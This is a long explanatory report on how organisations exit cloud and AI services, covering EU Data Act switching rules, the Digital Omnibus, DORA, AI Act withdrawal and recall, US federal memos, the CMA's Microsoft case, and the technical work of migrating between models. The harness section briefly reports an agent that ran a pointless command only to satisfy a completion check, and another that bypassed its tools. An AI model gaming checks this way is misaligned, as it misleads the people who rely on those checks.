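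Customers also need to know whether the Act covers their service. In its *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus*, the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, criticises the definition of "data processing service" because it does not clearly distinguish cloud services from other services that run on a cloud. Greenberg Traurig thinks this distinction could decide whether the switching rules apply to many SaaS products.

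### The Commission's model clauses

The Data Act required the European Commission to draw up non-binding standard clauses for cloud contracts. An expert group drafted clauses on subjects including switching and exit, termination, business continuity and liability, and the Commission then included them in a draft recommendation. Grant Thornton's *The EU Digital Omnibus* lists the clauses and a legal helpdesk among the measures meant to help companies apply the Act.

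The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks some of the clauses are more detailed than many cloud services need. That may be true of a small subscription, but a customer without a lawyer will find it easier to delete unneeded clauses than to write missing ones.

A more serious limitation is that a large provider can refuse the clauses. An office that buys a standard service from AWS or Microsoft will normally get the provider's own terms. Public bodies have somewhat more leverage because they can put the clauses in the tender documents, so bidders have to accept them or explain why not.

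### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules on 19 November 2025, two months after they began to apply, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU laws. The package's amendments to the AI Act are a separate law, in force since July 2026. The data part is still a proposal, as Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains.

The Commission wants to exempt two groups of contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025 from most of the switching rules. The first group covers services that the provider has largely adapted to a customer's needs. The second covers services from small and medium-sized providers and from somewhat larger companies called "small mid-caps". Neither exemption would cover IaaS, and the limits on switching charges would still apply to both groups.

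According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's reason is that the parties may have negotiated these contracts at length, and reopening them could be expensive. Simmons & Simmons' *Digital Omnibus Update* reports that Commission staff estimate the savings at about €1 billion for custom-made services and €500 million for smaller providers. But part of what providers save by not renegotiating is lost by their customers, who would have gained a better right to leave.

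In the Council, which represents the member states, a compromise text of 22 June 2026 kept the exemptions and added an express right for all providers to include proportionate early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. The Commission had proposed this right only for the exempted providers. The change would mostly move what the recitals already allow into the binding part of the Act, and it would leave "proportionate" undefined.

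Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Their objections covered much more than cloud contracts, but Austria had asked in September for "proportionate" switching duties, as APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026) reports.

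Parliament may take the opposite position. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes draft opinions from Parliament's legal affairs and internal market committees that would delete both exemptions. The committees warn that providers could relabel ordinary products as custom-made, and that old and new contracts would follow different rules for years. They also note that the Act already has an exception for services that really are custom-built. Both committees only advise on the file, which other committees lead.

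EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, raises similar concerns in *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus*. It adds that a customer may need to leave because of a security risk or a political dependency, as well as the price. It wants any exemption to be narrow and limited in time.

A time limit on the exemption would deal with the worst cases. Under the Commission's text, a ten-year contract signed in 2024 could stay exempt until 2034, while one that expired in 2027 would soon be replaced by a contract under the full rules. The Commission's concern about renegotiation costs justifies a delay of a year or two much better than a delay of eight.

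None of these changes is law as of early December 2026. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. The ban on switching charges will therefore take effect on 12 January 2027 under the existing text.

### What financial regulators ask for

The terms in Article 25 depend on the old provider still being in business and able to help. If the provider has gone bankrupt, or its data centres have stopped working, the office may have a contractual right to 30 days of continued service that nobody can supply. Financial regulators, who worry about banks suddenly being unable to make payments, also put duties on the customer.

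The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. When an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm needs an exit strategy that covers the supplier's failure, a decline in service quality and the end of the contract. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its customers. It must also identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data, and test and review the plan.

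DORA also requires the contract to include an "adequate" transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service. DORA sets no fixed length, but the period has to suit the complexity of the service, so a bank that expects to need 12 months should negotiate that at the start.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, asks firms in a 2021 statement on outsourcing to plan separately for two kinds of exit. In a planned exit, the firm leaves for commercial or strategic reasons and can choose the date. A "stressed exit" follows a breakdown such as the supplier's insolvency. The PRA lets the firm bring the work in-house, move it to a back-up supplier or use any other method, as long as its important services continue.

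In a planned exit, the benefits office can copy its database from the old cloud while both systems run. For a stressed exit, it needs a recent copy already stored elsewhere, and staff who can open that copy without the old provider's login system. It also needs to keep its exit plan outside the old cloud, so that staff can read it if that cloud fails.

### Testing an exit

An exit test can be done on paper. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing give the example of analysing the cost, staff and time that a transfer would take. This analysis takes little work and will catch a plan that depends on an engineer who has left, but it won't reveal that a backup is unreadable.

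The benefits office could test its exit by assuming that its cloud provider stops working at nine on a Monday morning. Staff would take the latest copy of the database kept outside the provider, restore it to another cloud, start the claims program there and run last week's 4,000 claims through it. They would compare how the program sorts the claims with the officers' final decisions, and try to open medical letters from a clerk's account, which the new permissions should block. They would also record how long each step takes.

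Suppose the plan allowed three working days and the test took eleven. About 800 claims arrive each working day and the five clerks together can sort 200, so the backlog would grow by 600 a day. It would reach 6,600 claims instead of the 1,800 the office expected. The office could then hire more clerks, keep the second system partly running or simplify the program, and test again.

The earlier model of the sorter's expected value gives a rough estimate of what such a test is worth. With a 0.3 probability of harm, the deployment was worth 17 − 0.3E, where E is the cost of leaving. The office may believe that leaving costs 5 when its untested plan has an even chance of failing, which would raise the cost to 30. The average exit cost is then 17.5, and the deployment is worth 11.75 instead of 15.5. Finding and fixing the weakness in advance is therefore worth up to 3.75, more than a third of the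 sorter's annual gain of 10.

The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, published a guide to cloud outsourcing in July 2025. The guide recommends that banks' plans for leaving a provider break the exit into tasks and estimate the skills, time and money each one needs. But supervisors do not routinely publish their assessments of individual banks' plans, so there is little public evidence of how many would work.

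In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived safely, but the platform failed immediately, affecting all of TSB's branches and a large share of its 5.2 million customers. The bank did not return to normal until December. In 2022 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority fined it £48.65 million for failures in managing the move and the supplier that ran the new platform. TSB had chosen its date, prepared for years and could still get help from its old supplier, advantages it would not have had in a stressed exit.

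Even a good test covers only one firm at a time. AWS and Microsoft take most of the revenue in the British cloud market, so many banks that use one have probably named the other as their fallback. If AWS failed, those using it would all need Azure's spare capacity in the same week. A bank that had tested its plan alone, when demand was low, could find no machines left to rent. Only a supervisor that sees all the plans together can notice this risk.

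### A right for customers or a duty on them

The Data Act covers far more organisations. A bakery with one online ordering system gets the same notice and transition periods as a bank, without having to write anything down. Many customers could never have negotiated such terms themselves.

But the right, like the fee terms in AWS's and Microsoft's British contracts, does little unless customers insist on it. Public enforcement has been slow to start in places. Germany's implementing law, which puts its Federal Network Agency in charge of enforcing the Data Act, took effect only on 30 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons, more than eight months after the Act began to apply. And a customer with no staff or tested substitute gains only a few months from the right, because it will still have nothing to switch to when the transition ends.

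A duty to prepare deals with that weakness, but it costs money every year, and somebody has to check that the preparation is genuine, because firms may otherwise write plans mainly to satisfy the supervisor. Since the duty falls on the customer, it also does little about a supplier that won't cooperate. A bank with an excellent plan for moving its records could still have a supplier that offered no usable export, which is why DORA regulates the contract as well as the customer.

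The duty is easiest to justify when people other than the customer would bear the loss. If the bakery can't take online orders for a fortnight, it bears most of the loss, so it can reasonably decide how much to prepare. A bank's failure hurts depositors, and a benefits office's failure hurts claimants who have no other office to go to. Neither DORA nor the PRA's expectations apply to the benefits office, even though its claimants may be less able to wait for their money than many of a bank's customers.

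A duty on such offices could be much lighter than the one on banks. It might cover only the systems that people's payments depend on and require one practical test a year, with the results going to the office's auditor. If four people on £50,000 a year spent a week on the test, it would cost about £4,000 in salaries.

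## What does the law require when an AI system has to be withdrawn or replaced?

Financial rules on exit planning do not apply to the benefits office, so it can decide whether to test its exit plan. AI law gives it less choice about whether to stop using a system. The rules, especially in the European Union, set out who must switch off a harmful system and who can order the shutdown, but they contain little about who will sort the claims afterwards.

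### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the withdrawal of an AI system as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A provider can therefore withdraw a system while its existing customers go on using it. A recall concerns systems that deployers already have, and means returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling them. An office that switched off its sorter would probably call that a withdrawal, but in the Act's terms it is closer to a recall.

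The distinction works better for packaged products than for hosted ones. The provider of a hosted sorter supplies it again for each claim, so a measure that ends supply could arguably cut off existing customers too.

The Act puts most of its duties on the provider, a term that covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use. The office wrote the program that sends claims to the model, so if it were in the EU it would probably be both provider and deployer of the sorter. The company that trained the model would be the provider only of the model. If the office had bought a finished sorter, the seller would be the provider.

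The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. Systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work without materially influencing decisions are excepted from this category. A sorter that puts a claim in the "pay" pile before an officer opens it probably does influence the result, even though an officer decides every claim.

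### Who has to stop the system

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. That phrase has a clear meaning for a robot arm, but the claims sorter could meet the requirement with a switch that disconnects it from the model, even if many claims then went unsorted.

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend use of a system when they have reason to think that, used as instructed, it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also tell the provider and the authorities. The auditor's report on claims in limited English would probably trigger this duty, because the fault may discriminate against some claimants. It is less clear how much the office would have to suspend. The duty covers the use of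 "that system", so on a strict reading the office would have to stop using the model for all 4,000 claims, not just the 800 in limited English. All 4,000 would then go to five clerks who can sort only 1,000.

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, providers that have reason to think their high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", and inform deployers where applicable. The article does not require them to give customers advance notice, keep an earlier version available or help find a substitute, so a provider that disabled a faulty sorter overnight and sent an email would have complied.

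If the office is the provider, it has this duty but cannot correct the model. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Amendments in July 2026 added fines for breaches. The office could use the agreement to secure temporary access to an older version of the model, although the Act does not require such a clause.

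### What the authorities can order

National authorities can intervene when an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If they find that the system also breaks the AI Act, they must require corrective action, which may include withdrawal or recall, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. The operator, a term that includes deployers, has at most 15 working days to comply. If it doesn't take adequate action, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system.

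The July 2026 amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also expanded the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. The office is now solely responsible for supervising most systems in which the same company or group developed both the model and the application. It has the powers of a national authority, including the power to recall systems, and can impose daily penalties on companies that fail to comply.

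Suppose the benefits office had bought a finished sorter from the company that trained the model. A national authority that suspected a breach by that company could ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it would act. If it took the full four months, about 17 weeks, the sorter would handle about 68,000 claims in the meantime. The national authority could still proceed against the benefits office, because independent deployers remain under national supervision.

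Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may also request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. These models can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as components of other companies' systems. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so what a provider would have to do to recall a model is unsettled, especially if people have already downloaded it.

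The provider of a hosted model could cut off every customer at once. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. Article 93 gives the provider's customers no right to be told about these talks or to take part in them.

### Rules that mostly do not apply yet

The July 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

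| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Powers of national authorities, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for high-risk systems that public authorities already use on the relevant date above | 2 August 2030 |
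| Duties for other high-risk systems already in use on that date | Only after a significant change in design |

The stop control and the duties to suspend, correct and recall are all postponed until December 2027. Until then, an authority that wanted to order the sorter switched off under the AI Act would have to find a breach of a rule that already applies, such as a ban on a particular practice. The requirements that the sorter most likely fails, on accuracy and biased data, do not apply yet. Data protection and equality law may offer another route.

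The rules in the last two rows of the table could discourage replacement. A bank that puts a credit-scoring system into service in 2026 and never significantly changes its design will stay outside the high-risk duties indefinitely. If it moves to a better model in 2029, that is probably a significant change, which would trigger the full set of duties, including an assessment of whether the system conforms to the Act. The transitional rules thus add to what Collingridge called entrenchment.

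The exemption saves companies from rebuilding systems they bought lawfully. The deadline for public authorities limits the problem, because the benefits office would have to comply by August 2030 whether or not it changed models.

Two provisions are relevant to who does the work after a system is stopped. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a system's effects on people's rights before first using it, and to describe what they will do if the risks materialise. The benefits office could respond with a staffing plan, or it could describe its complaints procedure, which the article also mentions. Neither provision requires a deployer to show that its work could continue without the system.

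### American rules for federal agencies

On 3 April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued two memoranda on federal agencies' AI. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers agencies' use of AI. Its main safeguards concern "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

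The memorandum gave agencies a year to document minimum practices for high-impact AI systems, including testing before launch and an impact assessment. If a use does not meet them, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. An agency also needs a plan for discontinuing a high-impact system that performs badly, and must stop using the system if it cannot reduce the risks properly. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, and it exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices.

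These rules are more direct than the EU's, but they also focus on stopping the use of an AI system. The impact assessment comes closest to planning for the work afterwards. In it, an agency must compare the AI's expected benefits with the agency's existing process and consider how both using and not using AI would affect people's rights. An agency that did this carefully would learn much of what it needed to know to return to that process.

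The exception for critical work is harder to defend. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice in writing if following it would increase risks overall or be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to the OMB and publish a summary. Suppose a federal benefits office has to pause its sorter for six weeks to carry out the required tests. If it had 20 clerks on call, it could not plausibly claim that the pause would stop its work, but if it had only five, 18,000 claims would pile up and it would have a good case for a waiver. The agencies that prepared least can therefore justify a waiver most easily. The OMB could reduce the problem by allowing such agencies a waiver only if they have a dated plan for building a fallback.

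M-25-21 only tells agencies to consider contract terms that prevent lock-in. M-25-22, the memorandum on buying AI, is more specific and covers invitations to bid issued after 1 October 2025. According to the National Law Review, contracts should protect agencies by having the vendor transfer knowledge and by making data and models portable. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* adds that contracts should address the government's rights to its data, to outputs and to "derived models", which would presumably include a model that a vendor has adjusted using an agency's past decisions.

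An executive order of July 2025 on political neutrality in language models directed agencies to add a decommissioning term to their contracts. Under that term, the vendor must pay to decommission a model if the agency ends the contract over a breach the vendor did not fix. Decommissioning costs would not obviously include paying the clerks who sort claims until another model is ready.

### Does the Data Act cover a hosted model?

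Cloud switching law requires the old service to keep running while a customer moves away from it. This helps the deployer of an AI system only if the system is a "data processing service". If the deployer rented servers and ran an open-weight model on them, the servers would clearly qualify. Whether a hosted model qualifies is less certain.

The definition requires on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that are scalable and elastic, and that customers can obtain and release with minimal effort. McGinley (2026), in *The Data Act*, a commentary from the law firm Matheson, considers this broad enough to include newer variants such as databases sold as a service. A hosted model has most of these features. The office shares the machines with other customers and can send ten claims or 10,000 without asking anyone.

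A provider could object that the office does not get computing resources. The office sends text and receives the name of a pile, and the provider decides which machines do the work. On this view, the model runs on a cloud but is not itself a cloud service, a distinction the European Law Institute finds unclear in the definition. If every service that runs on shared machines counted as a cloud service, a translation website might count too.

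The case for coverage seems stronger than the objection, because the Act's recitals include software and applications among computing resources. A model that a cloud provider sells from the same catalogue as its databases is probably covered. But the chapter on switching does not mention AI models, so the question will stay open until the Commission or a court addresses it.

Even if the Act applies, it binds the company that has the contract with the office, which here is the cloud provider. The provider may have no right to hand over anything that belongs to the developer. It would have to keep the contracted service running, but that duty might not preserve a particular version of the model if the contract lets the provider retire versions.

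The exception for custom-built services probably does not cover a model fine-tuned, or adjusted, for one customer. Fine-tuning gives the model new behaviour, but the hosting, the way customers reach the model and most of its abilities are the same for everyone. Many providers also sell fine-tuning from their catalogues, and catalogue services do not qualify. A supplier could still argue that sorting claims the office's way is the main feature the office pays for. The exception is much more likely to cover a complete case-handling system built for one ministry.

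### What the office could take with it

If the Act covers the sorter, the office could take its exportable data and its "digital assets", which are items such as applications that it has a right to use independently of the contract it is leaving. Neither term was written with AI in mind, and the answers below are interpretations of the definitions.

| Item | Can the office take it? | Main doubt |
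|---|---|---|
| Claims and letters it uploaded | Yes | None of substance |
| Its own prompts (the instructions sent with each claim) | Yes | Hidden instructions that the provider adds are probably trade secrets |
| Logs of claims and the model's answers | Yes, if the provider still has them | The provider may withhold safety scores or the model's hidden reasoning |
| Document index, which lets the model search the office's files | Probably | The method for building and ranking the index may be a trade secret |
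| Agent memory, the notes an AI agent keeps between tasks | Probably, if stored as text | The provider may store it in a form that reveals how its service works |
| Fine-tuned weights of an open-weight model | Probably | The model's licence has to allow it |
| Fine-tuned weights of a closed model | Probably not | Trade secrets and intellectual property |

The logs matter most to claimants whose cases the model missorted. The Data Act lets the office export logs but does not require the provider to keep them. The AI Act will partly fill this gap by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. At 4,000 claims a week, six months of logs would cover about 104,000 claims. If the auditor found a year-old fault, half of the affected claims might have no logs.

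Fine-tuned weights are the hardest case. Exportable data includes data that a customer's use of a service generates indirectly, and the office could argue that this covers the weights because they would not exist without its past decisions. A developer would reply that the weights mostly encode its own model, which is a trade secret and so not exportable. This reply is strong for a full copy of the adjusted model but weaker for an adapter, a small separate file that holds only the adjustments. However, an adapter is useless without the model it modifies.

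The office can also rely on the rule that a contract's exemption of trade secrets from export must not impede or delay switching. A developer could answer that the office can switch without the weights, because it can adjust another model with the old claims and decisions it used for fine-tuning. That seems right in law if the office kept a copy of them. If it sent the only copy to the provider, it should ask for that copy back before anything else, and the provider would have little ground to refuse.

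A US federal agency can avoid most of this dispute by settling its rights to derived models in the contract. A European buyer can do the same, and the Data Act makes the discussion easier to start because the provider must list what it will withhold.

The two bodies of EU law work poorly together when an authority orders a system off. Suppose the benefits office gets the maximum of 15 working days to comply. In the earlier example, a new model was ready twelve weeks after a two-month notice period. If the office began looking for a replacement on the day of the order, it would have the old sorter for three weeks and then rely on its clerks alone for about 17 more, and more than 50,000 claims would pile up. It could invoke its switching rights on the same day, but the provider could not lawfully keep a recalled system running during the transition, so the Data Act would protect little more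 than the office's files.

### The Microsoft case

Competition law may do more to help organisations replace an AI system. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is considering whether organisations that use Microsoft's business software can choose AI tools other than Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It opened the case on 14 May 2026 (CMA, *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem*, 2026) and said then that bundling, a lack of interoperability and default settings might be limiting customers' choices.

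On 16 October, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status, which would cover products that more than one million British businesses and public bodies use (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). The CMA cited barriers to switching and is looking at bundling and at rivals to Copilot (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*).

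These issues affect whether an organisation can replace an AI assistant as well as cancel it. An assistant that summarises correspondence has to read the mailbox. If Copilot could reach emails and documents in ways that other assistants could not, an office could switch it off quickly but have no comparable replacement. Bundling can also make a replacement more expensive. Suppose Microsoft charged £50 a month per person for its software with Copilot and £45 without it, while a rival assistant cost £15. An office that preferred the rival would pay £60 instead of £50, and the rival would have to cut its price to £5 to match the bundle.

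The CMA also published customer research by Jigsaw on what alternatives Microsoft's customers have and whether they can switch to them. Jigsaw had interviewed cloud customers for the earlier inquiry. Microsoft confirmed that it would not use confidentiality clauses to stop anyone from responding to the consultation.

On 2 December the CMA published the responses to its consultation and confirmed that it would decide by 13 February 2027 whether to designate Microsoft. Designation would not in itself change Microsoft's products or prices. The CMA has published a roadmap of areas where it might intervene, but it would have to gather more evidence and consult again before imposing a conduct rule. An office that wants to replace Copilot this winter has to rely on its existing terms with Microsoft.

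## What has to be rebuilt when one AI model replaces another?

Suppose the benefits office has found a rival to its present model and its contract lets it leave. An engineer can send claims to the new model in a few minutes by changing the line in the claims program that gives the model's name and address. Whether the claims are then sorted correctly depends on what the office built around the old model.

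Suppose too that, since the office installed the sorter, the developer has fine-tuned its model on past decisions, and the program can now search an index of benefit rules, look up a claimant's record and keep notes between tasks.

| Part | What carries over | What the office must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing if hosted; the file itself if open-weight | Choose and approve a new one |
| Instructions (prompts) | The text | Any wording that relied on the old model's habits |
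| Fine-tuning | The example claims and decisions | The training |
| Document index | The documents, and sometimes the index | The index, if the model that built it has gone |
| Tool connections | The tools and their descriptions | Checks on when and how the new model uses them |
| Agent memory | The notes | Checks that the new model acts on them |
| Tests | Marked claims and the scoring program | The test run, plus cases for new kinds of mistake |
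| Staff habits | Knowledge of the benefit rules | Officers' sense of where the sorter goes wrong |

Many developers seem to do little more than change the model's name in their code. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines 5,139 code changes on GitHub, a site where developers store and share programs, that moved away from models OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired or were retiring. The median change added six lines in programs that only sent instructions to a model, 63 where the model used tools, 155 where it searched documents and 693 where the developer had fine-tuned it, although only 62 programs had a fine-tuned model. Only 4.5% of the developers' messages mentioned a set of tests. A hobby project may not need tests, but a benefits office that replaced a model without them would learn about the new model's mistakes from complaints.

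### Instructions written for another model

Tursio sells software that turns plain-English questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration*, by its engineers Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), describes what happened when OpenAI retired GPT-4-32k, the model they had built on. Their instructions had passed every test on that model. The same instructions passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and guessed less. For example, if a user asked how something had changed "over time", it might leave out the command to sort the results by date.

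The engineers rewrote the instructions to spell out what the old model had inferred, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. The first migration took a couple of months. Later ones took a couple of weeks, probably because the company already had a set of 110 test questions and a routine for using it.

The office could have the same trouble. Its instructions may say to put a claim with no rent letter in the "ask for more papers" pile. The old model also put claims there when the letter was two years out of date, though nobody had told it to. A new model that follows the instructions more literally might put those claims in the "pay" pile.

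Rewriting the instructions does not always help. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team rewrote the instructions for one candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better than the original. The service answers questions from texts it receives with each request, so its model probably has less to infer than Tursio's does.

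### Same score, different mistakes

Two models with the same average score can fail on different cases. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 test questions. They asked each model every question 50 times because a model's answers can vary between tries. They counted a question as changed only if the share of right answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

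By that standard, performance changed on 12% to 24% of the questions in each comparison. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, average scores rose on all three subjects (graduate-level knowledge, hard mathematics and following instructions), but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 5% to 8% of the questions.

Format caused part of the trouble. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking allowed small differences in format. A human reader would hardly notice such differences, but if the claims program expects "pay" and receives "Pile: pay", it may not be able to file the claim.

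The office can't save effort by testing only the claims most at risk. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined updates to open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama and found no measure that reliably predicts which cases an update will break.

Replacing a model affects officers as well as engineers. Suppose both models missort 5% of claims, or 200 a week, and half of the new model's mistakes are on claims the old one sorted correctly. The officers have learned to double-check self-employed claimants, where the old model was weak, and to trust the rest. The new model makes 100 mistakes a week on claims they no longer check. They may have to relearn which claims to check every year or so, since Anthropic tells users that it has historically deprecated most models about a year after release.

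A model may also seem to change when nobody has replaced it. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggested that a silent change in the provider's infrastructure was the cause. Random variation could explain the result equally well. Telling the two apart would take something like Xu and Wu's 50 repetitions.

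### Fine-tuning, indexes, tools and memory

Even an office with a legal right to take its fine-tuned weights has to train the new model on its old claims and decisions, and it can do so only if its supplier still allows fine-tuning. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, and every version that customers have fine-tuned, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers can no longer start new training jobs from 6 January. Microsoft, which hosts the same model, will keep fine-tuned versions running until October 2027. When Microsoft extended support for fine-tuned versions of an earlier model, it acknowledged that some customers could not retrain and evaluate a replacement in the few months they had left.

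A document index depends on a different kind of model, an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Changing the model that sorts claims leaves the index intact. But if the embedding model is withdrawn, searches that use a new one won't match the stored numbers, and the office has to process every document again. Google gave developers six weeks' notice of one such retirement, in January 2026. Google Cloud, which sells the same embedding model to businesses, listed the model's retirement for April 2027.

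The software around an agent, called its harness, controls which tools the model can use, what it sees and when it has finished. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes moving a harness developed with one model to a GPT model. The harness required the model to confirm that it had finished by calling a tool a second time. The GPT model instead replied in text that it was done, and the harness warned it that it had not used a tool. The model then ran a harmless command to satisfy the warning, which restarted the cycle. In 21 runs, about 24% of the total, the agent had already solved the task when time ran out.

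A harness can also work well with a model it wasn't trained with. *HarnessNet* (2026) trained a harness on simulated household tasks with a small Qwen model, then replaced that model with two others. Without the harness, all three models failed most tasks. With it, Google's Gemma succeeded on 69% and Ornith on 50%. Ornith's developers built it from the same Qwen model, so staying within a model family does not guarantee the better result.

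An agent's notes are usually text, which any model can read, but models differ in how much they act on them. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested the same carried-over material on three models. The material raised compliance by 5.8 percentage points on Gemma and made no significant difference on GLM or DeepSeek. If the office's agent has noted that a certain landlord's letters are often forged, a new model might read the note and still put the claim in the "pay" pile.

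### How many claims would prove the replacement is as good?

Suppose the old model missorts 5% of claims and the office believes the new one does too. It wants to rule out that the new model is worse by some margin, δ. If *p* is the error rate, the number of test claims needed for each model is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The 1.645 gives a model that really is worse by δ at most a 5% chance of being approved, and the 0.842 gives an equally good model an 80% chance. To rule out a rise of two points, or 80 more missorted claims a week, the office needs about 1,470 claims per model. To rule out a rise of one point, or 40 more a week, it needs about 5,870, because halving the margin quadruples the sample.

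Running the models costs little, but somebody has to decide the right pile for each claim. The officers' past decisions may be unreliable, because the old model's choice of pile may have influenced them. Clerks should therefore read each claim and mark the right pile without seeing where the old model put it. At 40 claims a day, marking 1,470 takes one clerk 37 working days, or the office's five clerks a little over seven. Marking 5,870 would occupy all five for nearly six weeks. The office has to mark each claim only once, because it can run both models on the same claims.

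An average can hide the fault that the auditor found. A random sample of 1,470 claims would contain only about 294 in limited English. Even if that group's error rate were only 5%, a sample of that size could rule out only a rise of about 4.5 points or more. To apply the two-point standard to that group, the office would need 1,470 claims in limited English, nearly two weeks' worth.

The office can approve a more accurate replacement after testing fewer claims. If the new model's true error rate is 4%, the office needs about 590 claims per model to show that it is not two percentage points worse than the old one. The office can reuse the marked claims for the next replacement, as long as the benefit rules and forms stay the same.

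Companies often test with less data. Casey and colleagues used 200 questions from each of two public collections and a smaller internal set. Nova 2 Lite appeared to be 4.9 points more accurate than the old model on the internal questions, with a 90% interval from 0.2 to 10.1 points. To save labour, they had another AI model mark the answers and checked a sample by hand. The best automatic marker accepted an estimated 37.5% of the internal answers that people had judged wrong. The statistical adjustment for these errors is one reason the intervals are wide.

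### Common interfaces and the Model Context Protocol

A gateway is software that accepts requests in one format and passes them to many providers' models. With a gateway, the office could change models by editing a setting. Only 3% of the changes in Kim's study were in programs that already had a gateway or something similar. Those programs were nearly as likely as the others to switch models only after the old one was gone.

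A common format cannot make models behave alike. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) ran one agent on three model families through a single gateway and found six failures, two of which produced no error message. In one of those two, the agent bypassed its tools. The permitted settings also differ. Many programs set "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary, to a low value for consistency. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the company's newer models reject requests that change this setting from its default.

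The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a shared way to connect AI applications to tools and data. Without a shared protocol, an organisation with three AI applications and ten tools might need 30 separate connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool has to support the protocol once, which makes 13 pieces of work. The office could build one MCP connection to its claimant records and keep it when it changed models.

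MCP also depends less on one company than it did. In December 2025 it moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, and its existing maintainers stayed in charge (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 version includes changes that break older connections, and Jones (2026) warned that developers would have work to do. But the project now promises at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Agentic AI Foundation Updates Core Features of the Model Context Protocol*. The connection to the records could therefore outlast several models.

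MCP carries the model's request to the tool, but the model still decides what to request. A new model might search for a claimant by surname where the old one used the reference number, and open the wrong person's file. MCP also does not cover the rest of the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes, as a starting point, describing every harness by the same eight components so that people can compare harnesses and record changes.

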